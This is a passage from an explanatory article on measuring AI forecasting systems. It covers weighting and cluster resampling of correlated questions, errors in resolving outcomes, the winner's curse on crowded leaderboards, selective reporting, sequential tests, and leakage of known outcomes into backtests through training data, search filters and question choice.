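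Metaculus gave a repeated question a weight of ½ the second time it was asked, ⅓ the third time and ¼ the fourth. It did this because the repeats were correlated and because it worried that entrants could copy the forecasts others had made the first time. Staff used their judgement to weight questions that were merely similar, such as those about Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's approval ratings a month apart. About 40% of all questions kept a weight of 1, and the others got between 0.4 and 0.6.

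Weighting the questions changed the rankings on the September 22, 2024 leaderboard. mf-bot-1, a simple Metaculus bot built on GPT-4o, rose from 13th to 6th. It had scored below −25 on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, and the weighted leaderboard counted the three as 1.5 questions. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these changes as a sign of how much noise remained. mf-bot-1 may not have deserved 6th place, since it may be bad at forecasting geomagnetic storms.

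The adjustment has mattered less since then. In the last quarter of 2024, the 280 questions that only bots answered had a total weight of about 238. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, removing the weights in spring 2026 would have kept the same bots in the top ten and swapped only the 8th and 10th. One likely reason is that, since early 2025, the tournament has asked directly for a number where it used to ask several yes-or-no questions about thresholds, which removes one source of correlation.

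### Resampling whole groups

The main alternative to weights is the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole groups of questions, such as all 15 on mpox, instead of single questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes it. With 500 questions on 50 stories, the program draws 50 stories at random, allowing repeats, and takes all ten questions from each. It calculates the average difference between the two forecasters, repeats the draw thousands of times and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

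*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used this method, with 10,000 draws, to compare forecasting methods on 1,587 questions. The method doesn't require a guess at ρ, because the correlation between scores within a group is already present in the data. It also doesn't change the scores, so mf-bot-1 would have remained 13th, with a wider margin of error.

The tester still has to judge where one group ends and the next begins. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) examined a 2026 sample of Polymarket contracts that included 12 about the United States and Venezuela and six about the United States and Iran, with a single event settling several contracts at once. Those groups are easy to see. But Jerfy (2026), in *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting*, points out that news about cryptocurrency regulation and interest-rate decisions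 both affect contracts on Bitcoin and Ether. A tester could reasonably treat contracts on Bitcoin, Ether and interest rates as one group or as three.

Groups that are too narrow make the margin of error too small, while groups that are too broad leave too few to resample. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and warns that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have rates of 8% to 12%. For small tests with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups instead of the usual large-sample formulas.

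With either method, a tester who has already seen the scores can choose weights or groups that favour a preferred system. Metaculus planned to fix its weights when it launched each question. Miller also recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions, which would let a buyer see when a 500-question record covers only a dozen events.

### Automated question generation

For FutureSearch's question-writing pipeline, Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had AI agents propose up to seven questions from each, which gave 14,073 candidates. Other agents rated each candidate for quality, ambiguity and whether its outcome could be looked up, and the pipeline kept only those with top marks. After removing duplicates, it had 1,499 left, or about one in nine. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a smaller cut,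 from 1,000 generated questions to 302, though people did the last round of filtering by hand.

All of FutureSearch's questions concerned the last eleven weeks of 2025. Sorting them by topic gave 12 clusters, including Gaza diplomacy (121 questions), hurricanes and other extreme weather (84), and Iran's nuclear programme (61). The agents had instructions to avoid questions that a forecaster could answer by betting on a few shared causes. To check for variety, the researchers had a language model compare 180 pairs of questions from the same cluster. It rated 70% of the pairs completely different and 2% quite similar, and it found no duplicates.

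That check is good evidence that the questions don't repeat each other, but weak evidence that they are independent, because it compared the people and events they name and not whether their outcomes were related. Four of the published examples ask whether the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season would have at least 15 named storms, have at least four major hurricanes, exceed a threshold for total storm energy, and be classified as above normal by the US weather agency. A busy season would make yes more likely for all four. Similarly, a ceasefire in Gaza could affect both the questions about hostage releases and those about aid trucks.

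Even a correlation of 0.01 between questions in the same cluster would make the 1,499 questions equivalent to about 540 independent ones, fewer than the 780 needed to detect a ten-point error. Because the clusters vary in size, m here is 181, the size of the cluster that the average question belongs to. The real correlation is probably close to zero for a topic as broad as court cases and much higher for hurricanes. A cluster bootstrap that grouped questions by event or source article would give a better estimate than any assumed ρ.

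Questions can also be correlated because of how they are written. FutureSearch found that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A system that has learned this pattern scores better across such questions, even if the institutions are unrelated.

### Resolution errors

FutureSearch had three AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up each outcome, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a fourth when they disagreed. An expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. Three should have been annulled, meaning cancelled because nobody could properly establish the outcome. The agents made four errors, giving two wrong answers and missing two annulments. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions need annulment and that the agents resolve about 5% wrongly. Because the expert checked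 only 100 questions, the agents' true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. Metaculus, which has mostly relied on human question writers, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

Errors like these do more than add noise. Suppose a fraction η of yes-or-no outcomes is flipped at random. An event with a true probability p will then go down as a "yes" with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p.

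If 5% of questions are resolved wrongly, events with a 99% chance of happening are recorded as happening only 94% of the time, so the best-scoring forecast is 94% rather than the correct 99%. The table compares a forecaster who correctly says 99% with one who hedges by saying 95%. A positive number means the correct forecaster scores better on average.

| Outcomes flipped | Lead on the Brier score | Lead on the log score |
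|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 2% | about 0 | −0.008 |
| 5% | −0.0023 | −0.056 |

If 2% of outcomes are flipped, which is the rate of plainly wrong answers in FutureSearch's sample, the hedger wins on the log score. At 5%, the hedger wins on both scores. Adding more questions won't help, because the errors shift the average itself. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes the general problem that mistakes in the data used to check forecasts can make the wrong forecaster look best.

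The effect is large only near 0% and 100%. Paleka and colleagues work out the case where true probabilities are spread evenly between those extremes. At an error rate of 5%, a forecaster gets the best log score by keeping forecasts between 9% and 91%, but this improves the score by only 0.005 per question. The distortion is much more serious for a record full of questions with near-certain answers, such as whether an unlikely war will start.

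*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to adjust scores so that the errors cancel on average, provided the tester knows the error rates. An estimate of those rates from 100 checks is not very reliable. Checking by hand is more reliable, but at FutureSearch's average of 13 minutes a question, all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. A faster option is to check every question on which either system scored very badly, since those affect the log score most.

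Real errors aren't entirely random, either. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. Errors like this raise the scores of systems that lean towards "no", and perhaps also of systems that rely on the same searches as the agents.

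### More questions or more events

Automation shortens the wait, but not in proportion to the number of questions. In a quarter with 100 separate news stories and a ρ of 0.3 within each, ten questions per story make 1,000 questions, worth about 270 independent ones. Doubling the number of questions per story would raise the effective number only to about 300, whereas doubling the number of stories instead would raise it to about 540.

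With this correlation, exposing a ten-point error with 1,000 six-week questions a quarter takes about ten months instead of four. With only one question on each of the 100 stories, it would take two years, so the extra questions are still worth having as long as nobody treats them as independent.

Spreading questions over time is an easy way to reach more stories. Metaculus (2026) runs a fully automated contest, MiniBench, with about 60 new questions every two weeks, although it acknowledges on its *MiniBench* page that the format sacrifices some diversity. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) instead use a single forecast date, July 1, 2026, for all 287 questions in their first release, which is a backtest. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods to avoid relying on just one, and Wang, Wang and Deng's pipeline can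 generate a new set of questions for another past date. In a live test, adding periods requires waiting. An event like the COVID-19 pandemic can affect nearly every question open at the time, and a system tested in a single year has faced at most one or two such events.

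## Choosing winners from a crowded leaderboard

The sample sizes worked out so far apply when a tester picks two forecasters before seeing any scores. But most people hear about an AI forecaster because it topped a leaderboard, and the top entrant has usually been lucky as well as good.

If k entrants are equally skilled, only luck separates their scores, and the best score will overstate its owner's skill by an amount that grows with k. On average, the overstatement is about z standard errors, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share 0.625/(k + 0.25) of the area above it. For 173 entrants, that share is 0.36%, which gives an average overstatement of about 2.7 standard errors.

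The table compares each entrant with an equally good reference forecaster. As before, the forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points on events with even odds, so the standard error is 0.010 after 100 questions and 0.0036 after 780.

| Equally good entrants | Best entrant's lead in standard errors | Brier lead after 100 questions | Brier lead after 780 questions | Chance of at least one "significant" lead |
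|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 50% |
| 173 | 2.70 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 99% |

The top scorer on a crowded leaderboard tends to look better than it is because luck helped put it there, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Even after 780 questions, the top scorer among 173 equally skilled entrants will appear to lead by about 0.01, which is as large as the penalty for a ten-point error.

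The winner's curse grows slowly once the field is large. Wilson reports that 274 bots entered Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, up from 173 in spring. That increase raises the expected overstatement only from 2.70 to 2.85 standard errors.

### The spring 2026 bots

Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 spring bots, and outside developers entered the other 111. Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions using a peer score, which compares a bot's log score with those of the other entrants on the same question. An average entrant therefore gets about zero. These are the top ten.

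| Rank | Bot | Questions answered | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 296 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
| 4 | manticAI | 293 | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 289 | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 297 | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 |
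| 8 | CumulativeBot | 246 | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |
| 9 | mmBot | 290 | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 270 | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

GreeneiBot2's interval implies a standard error of 1.9 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good and had similar standard errors, the best would typically have averaged about 5 points by luck, and more than 7 in fewer than one tournament in forty. GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9, so it is clearly better than the average bot.

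It is much less clear whether the top bot is better than the other nine, because all ten intervals include a score of 16. If the ten bots were equally good, with a true average of 15.9 and standard errors of 2.3 points, luck alone would typically put the best at about 19.4 and the worst at about 12.4, a wider spread than the actual one. A paired comparison on shared questions might separate a few of the bots, but the ranking from 1 to 10 is mostly noise.

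GreeneiBot2's true average is probably below the observed 18.9, but by less than five points. An expected overstatement of five points assumes 173 equally skilled competitors, and most of the field was far behind. Among ten closely matched competitors, the expected overstatement is 1.54 standard errors, or about three points for GreeneiBot2.

The ranking also depends on the questions. On the 99 questions that professional forecasters also answered, eight of the top ten bots stayed in the top ten, but manticAI fell from fourth to ninth. Those 99 are part of the 297, so a new set of questions would probably change the ranking more.

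Metaculus also ranked 65 of its own bots, which all use the same prompt with different language models. The GPT-5.1 bot came first with 11.3 points, and the bot with the newer GPT-5.2, at the same reasoning setting, came third with 8.6. The intervals of all the top twelve bots include 8, so this ranking is little reason to prefer the older model.

### How the 100th-best forecaster can win

The winner of a large forecasting tournament may not be one of the best entrants, as Aldous (2019) showed by simulation in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. This can happen even though the better forecaster usually wins a long one-on-one contest. In simulated 100-question contests, a forecaster who was typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 points 78% of the time.

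The simulated tournament has 300 contestants and 100 questions, with ten questions at each true probability from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. Each contestant has a typical error, σ. When the true probability is p, the contestant forecasts either p + σ or p − σ at random (cut off at 0 and 1). The errors rise evenly from zero for the best contestant to 30 points for the worst. The contestant with the lowest total Brier score wins.

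The winner was most often someone near 100th place in true accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

The best contestants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score and effectively count as one entrant. Contestants whose forecasts are off by about ten percentage points score worse on average, but their errors differ from one another. When there are many of them, someone's errors will happen to favor the outcomes that occurred, and that contestant can outscore the best forecasters.

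The arithmetic is simplest if every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster then always totals 25. A contestant with error σ has an expected total of 25 + 100σ², with a standard deviation of 10σ. Aldous expects a winning total of about 23, and reaching it takes good luck worth

(2 + 100σ²)/(10σ)

standard deviations. A contestant who is off by 5 points needs 4.5, and one who is off by 25 points needs 3.3. The requirement is lowest, at 2.8, for an error of 14 points, which belongs to roughly the 140th-best contestant.

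The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised the errors to between 15 points for the best contestant and 45 for the worst, better forecasters were more likely to win. Even then, the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best forecasters than one might guess. This version is probably closer to an actual tournament, because real elections and wars are hard to predict.

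Aldous sees a more serious problem in the model's assumption that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, and AI entrants may have even more in common because many use the same few language models and news services. If the luck in any two entrants' scores has a correlation of r, the winner's expected lead from luck over the field shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With 173 entrants and an r of 0.5, it falls from 2.7 standard errors to 1.9. The simulation therefore shows what can happen in a large field, but it doesn't estimate how often mediocre bots win.

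### Entries that nobody sees

The number of entrants on a leaderboard can understate the number of attempts. The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the organisers let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, plus another 16 on the leaderboard for images. (Singh and several of the others work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

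To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. The higher of two identical copies' scores would therefore overstate the model's true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 would overstate it by about 22.

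The gain from picking the best of several versions is larger when the versions really differ, but part of that gain is deserved because the developer is also picking a better model. The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from ten versions in another.

LMArena also says that any developer may submit as many versions as its capacity allows. The rule is the same for everyone, but it still favors the developer with the most versions. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

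The leaderboard has since adopted a different remedy. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several anonymous versions and withdraw them, but the score of any version they release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. This removes the inflation as long as the final score depends only on the new votes.

Forecasting tournaments leave less room for a team to gain by entering many bots. Metaculus allowed only one bot per person or team in its first bot tournament, and the rules in its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow one prize-eligible bot per user, but two bots with Preseen's name still finished in the spring top ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that three entries from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's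 preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. Luck raises the best score among three equally good entries by only 0.85 standard errors on average, so this is a minor problem. Taking three top places may even be good evidence of skill, unless the entries made such similar forecasts that they all benefited from the same luck.

ForecastBench also accepts anonymous teams, which its main leaderboard hides by default. In July, one anonymous team ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. An anonymous developer can wait for the results and then decide whether to claim the entry. Readers can still count the anonymous entries, which is impossible with tests that a company runs internally.

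If 50 developers each privately compare their system with an equally good benchmark, and only those with a statistically significant lead publish, there is a 72% chance that at least one will publish.

Publishing only significant results also exaggerates real leads. If a system's true lead is 0.01 and a test on 100 questions has a standard error of 0.01, its observed lead has to reach 0.0196 to be significant. The leads that pass this filter average 0.025, two and a half times the true value.

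At a prediction-market conference, Alexander met a founder who had turned $35 into $2 million and another who was beating the stock market by 25%. A founder whose bot had lost everything would have had less reason to speak up, a kind of selection called survivorship bias.

Luck alone is still a poor explanation for the $2 million, if the founder's account is complete. At fair prices, a trader without skill can't expect to make money, so the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 57,000 is at most 1 in 57,000. Among 50 unskilled start-ups, the chance of even one such success is less than 1 in 1,000. Among a million unskilled gamblers, though, you could expect as many as 17 successes, so it matters whether the founder started the company before or after the winning streak.

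### Answering only some of the questions

An entrant can also improve its record by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that average Brier scores reward such selection. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a perfect forecast of a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.21. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen the average whatever the outcome.

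Measuring each forecaster against the crowd reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, saying 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. A forecaster who usually beats the crowd by more than that would lower their average by answering.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores. In spring, the bots futuresearch and winstonBot answered 51 and 137 questions. Their averages would have put both in the top five, but by total score they came 41st and 21st. An average over 51 questions has a standard error more than twice as large as one over 288, so a ranking by average would favour bots that got lucky on a few questions. But under Metaculus's method, an excellent bot that starts late or specialises in one subject will rank low.

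Summed scores also give forecasters a reason to copy the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen show that copying the crowd's average always beats leaving a question blank. Suppose half the crowd says 40% and half says 60%. Whatever the outcome, a forecaster who copies the 50% average gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.26 that the crowd's members average. Over 300 such questions, the copier gains 3 points. An expert who beats the crowd by 0.05 on each of 50 questions gains only 2.5.

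Entrants can also manipulate relative scores by creating extra accounts that forecast badly on the same questions, which raises the scores of everyone else who answered them. Limiting the number of bots per user helps prevent this.

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), ForecastBench requires entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions and counts any missing forecast as 50%. The simplest way to compare only two systems is to use the questions both answered and check how many each skipped.

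### Choosing the measure afterwards

Even with fixed entrants and questions, there are many ways to calculate a winner. GreeneiBot2 had the highest total in spring. On the 99 questions shared with the professionals, it averaged 20.5 points, but Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 on the 71 it answered. Either developer could truthfully claim first place among the leading bots.

Splitting the results by subject gives a system more chances to lead by luck. Metaculus's spring questions covered 17 categories, from elections to cryptocurrencies. If a system is exactly as good as its rival in all of them, and the results in different categories are independent, it still has a 35% chance of a statistically significant lead in at least one. If its developer reports only that category, the system will seem to be better than its rival there.

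Trying several scores on the same questions is less risky than trying several sets of questions, because the Brier score and the log score usually rank forecasters the same way. Their rankings can differ on rare events, so a developer should choose one before seeing the outcomes.

### Announcing at the right moment

A developer with a growing record can check it after every batch of questions and announce the result as soon as it looks good. If two forecasters are equally good and the tester applies the usual 5% significance test at regular intervals, the chance of finding a significant difference at least once is 14% with five checks and 25% with twenty. With unlimited checks, a significant difference is certain to appear eventually. About half of these false alarms favour the developer's system.

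Metaculus's tournaments end on fixed dates, but ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night. According to Dominus, an AI system's market score first passed the superforecasters' on June 29, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the new ranking in July and warned that the results might shift as more questions resolved. First taking the lead on a leaderboard that changes nightly is weaker evidence than holding the same lead on a date chosen in advance.

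Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often people check the results. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) adapts these tests to forecasting by turning the comparison into a series of bets. A tester starts with $1 and, before each question, stakes part of the money on one forecaster getting the better score. The odds are set so that the tester can't expect to profit if that forecaster is no better than its rival on average.

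If the forecaster is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, by the same reasoning as for the founder's $35. The tester can therefore stop and announce a result at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches $20. Testing in both directions requires two such accounts, each with a threshold of $40. The running total is called an e-process.

The matching series of confidence intervals is called a confidence sequence. It has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in the record, rather than at one chosen point. For the even events in the earlier examples, the simplest version extends on either side of the observed difference by

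(s/n) × √[(n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ)/(0.05²ρ))],

where n is the number of questions so far, s is the standard deviation of the score differences, and ρ is a constant that the tester fixes in advance. The choice of ρ determines when the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. At that point it extends about 3.0 s/√n on either side, compared with 1.96 s/√n for an ordinary interval.

A test whose results can be checked at any time therefore has to be longer. The tester may need up to about 1,500 questions, instead of 780, to have an 80% chance of exposing a ten-point error on events with even odds. But the test can end much earlier if one forecaster is far better.

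Choe and Ramdas recommend a version that estimates the variance from the data. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, its intervals always contained the true average difference. Ordinary 95% intervals missed it at some point in far more than 5% of runs, and that share kept rising as the record grew.

One comparison covered 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Las Vegas betting odds had a better average Brier score than the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The difference became clear only after about 10,000 games, because the two sources usually gave similar probabilities.

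Choe and Ramdas's comparison of two methods of forecasting rain in Brussels shows why announcing a winner early can be premature even with a valid test. One method had a significant lead by 2012, lost it later that year, and didn't regain it until 2016. The early result was correct about the average up to that point, but Choe and Ramdas say that any prediction that a lead will last needs further assumptions.

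### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for testing many entrants, divides the 5% threshold by the number of entrants. With 173 bots, each has to pass at the 0.03% level, which means scoring about 3.6 standard errors above average. All ten of the leading spring bots pass. The lowest of them, Preseen-Chestnut, scored 5.6 standard errors above average.

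Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false claim. Someone looking for promising systems may accept a few false claims among many true ones. For that purpose, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false. The tester lists the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × i/m, where i is its place in the list. Every entrant up to that place counts as a discovery.

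Suppose five systems have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. At a 5% false discovery rate, their Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as discoveries. Bonferroni would accept only the first. When Dominus applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 527 ForecastBench entries, none had a demonstrable lead over the market price.

A claim that someone made before seeing the data doesn't need this correction. Dominus argues that the AI system Cassi is exempt because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled it out three weeks earlier. But the institute singled out Cassi because it already led the same leaderboard, so most of the test data had also helped to select it. The exemption fits the superforecasters better, since they were the benchmark from the start.

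Neither correction adjusts the size of a lead. An entrant that passes is probably better than average, but its score still includes whatever luck helped it pass.

### Plans and fresh questions

Developers can avoid most of these problems with preregistration, which means publishing a plan before the first question opens. The plan should name the system, the rival, the questions, the score, the equivalence margin and the end date. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe a partial version of this in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench publishes each set of forecasts one day after submission and starts resolving them after two weeks, so nobody can quietly change or delete a forecast. But developers can still choose later which entries to advertise. A team that entered a new version in every fortnightly round would have 26 in a year, and if they were all equally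 good, luck alone would make the best one look about two standard errors better than it is.

The most direct remedy for the winner's curse is to test the winner again on new questions. Luck from the first round doesn't carry over, so the second score is not inflated. Metaculus does something similar when it selects its bot team on one set of questions and compares that team with professionals on another.

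Superforecasters' results after they were selected are also evidence of their skill. The Good Judgment Project moved its top performers into elite teams each year, and they stayed accurate over hundreds of new questions. Aldous suggests scrutinising the assumption that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability. That caution is justified for a single tournament, but repeated success on new questions is hard to explain by luck.

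If the number of questions is limited, a retest will be less precise than the full record. Using 200 of 300 questions to choose a winner leaves only 100 for the retest, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be with all 300. If a buyer retests ten equally good finalists and picks the best, the winner's retest score will again be too high, by about 1.5 standard errors. If the buyer names a single finalist before the retest, its retest score won't have this bias.

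## How known answers leak into tests on past events

At 100 questions a quarter, a live test takes eight years to reveal a five-point error. A backtest of the same size can take a day or so, and it can include events from before the model existed.

A test on past events measures forecasting skill only if the system has no access to the outcomes. Information about them can leak in through the model's training, its searches and the choice of questions, often without the tester noticing.

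### Outcomes in the training data

A model trained on text from 2025 can recall who won the 2024 US presidential election, so its "forecast" of that election is not evidence of forecasting skill. A model can also infer answers it hasn't seen. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model that has learned who won an election can infer that the same candidate won their party's primary.

Memorised answers can also make a new model look like a better forecaster than its predecessor. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, point out that this year's training data covers events that were still in the future for last year's models. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed set of 500 questions about 2025. A model with a 2024 training cutoff has to forecast the answers, but its successor, with a 2026 cutoff, was trained on data that contains many of them. The successor will score better even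 if its judgement hasn't improved.

### Approximate training cutoffs

Even the natural precaution, asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, may not prevent leaks. Developers publish that date to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Paleka and colleagues note that the date may cover only the main stage of training. Later stages can use newer material, such as users' ratings of answers. Some developers, including Mistral, give no explicit date for some models.

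The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After Paleka and colleagues added only an instruction stating that its cutoff was November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two met on November 15 at a summit of Pacific countries. They acknowledge that this could have been a lucky guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

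Information about later events can also reach a model after training. Anthropic's chat application adds standing instructions to every conversation with Claude. For a model with a training cutoff of November 2024, those instructions reportedly said that Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Anyone who used the application to backtest forecasts of American policy would have unintentionally given the model the election result.

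### Search results with later knowledge

In a backtest, the tester usually sets the search engine's date filter to exclude anything published after the supposed forecast date.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* by collecting about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer directly. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched people's on only 76% of a checked sample. A bot that reads ten pages per question will also find fewer leaks than one that reads a hundred.

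The table gives one of the study's examples for each way the information got through.

| Type of leak | Question and forecast date | Page that the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| Updated page | Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? (November 2021) | A missile database from 2017, updated through 2023 |
| Related articles | The same question | A 2016 article beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023 |
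| Wrong date | Will another state join NATO before 2024? (November 2021) | A page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining in 2023 |
| Missing event | Will the US and Iran go to war by 2024? (October 2021) | A timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that lists no war |

Later information leaks into search results less often when the forecast date is more recent, because pages have had less time to change. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for dates in 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

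Even a page that hasn't changed since its publication can leak information about later events, because today's search engine determines which old pages appear. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, including one on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The date had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "Yamal" limited to pages from the first half of 2022 returned, among the top five results, a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, a future football star who was then 14. Together, these examples make it likely that hindsight influenced the rankings, though nobody can prove it for any one of them.

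A tester who tries to delete every page with later information can make a backtest too easy. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. A real forecaster would have had to cope with the misleading original, but the filter removes the article altogether. Financial records have a similar problem. In 2002, Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the figures that investors saw at the time.

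### Questions that give away their answers

Merely including a question in a backtest can reveal its outcome. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

For example, a question from 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a tester used it in 2025, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The timing can also reveal a yes. A 2024 study led by Danny Halawi, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, included a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The question was in the set because it had resolved by January 2024, and only a yes could have resolved it that early. Paleka and colleagues found this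 flaw in at least 3.8% of that study's questions and at least 10% of those in another collection.

Questions written afterwards from news reports reveal their answers more often, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask unless someone had found one there. To measure the problem, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to guess the answers from the wording alone. It got more than 80% right on yes-or-no questions from one news-based collection, where guessing would get 50%. On questions that people had written for Metaculus, it got only 55% right.

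Questions written from later news articles also leave out some failures. In 2024, someone might reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the correct answer was zero, but few later articles would mention it, so the question is less likely to be written.

Testers using resolved questions can avoid this problem by keeping only those for which any of the possible answers could have been confirmed by now. In 2025, they could ask whether the Queen would live to see 2024, but not whether she would reach 100, because a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. Writing questions in advance avoids the bias towards reported events. Bosse and colleagues had their agents finish writing questions by October 2, 2025, about events from October 15 onwards, so the outcomes couldn't influence which questions they wrote.

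Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that published scores would fall without these shortcuts. Some flaws might also help all systems equally and leave the rankings unchanged. But a developer claiming human-level accuracy, rather than an improvement over last year's model, can't rely on unchanged rankings.

### The dispute over a "superhuman" bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a free forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it performed about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and called it superhuman because such crowds beat nearly all individuals. The bot was a simple scaffold around GPT-4o that searched for articles, listed and weighed the reasons for and against an event, and then checked and adjusted its first estimate.

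The evidence was a backtest of the bot on 177 Metaculus questions. The researchers assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they limited the news search by date. The bot was on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of the questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

On 177 questions, that difference is about one question. The researchers gave a margin of 1.4 points for the bot, but the ordinary standard error of a score near 87% on so few questions is about 2.5 points. This kind of accuracy is also a poor measure because it gives the same credit for saying 51% as for saying 99%.

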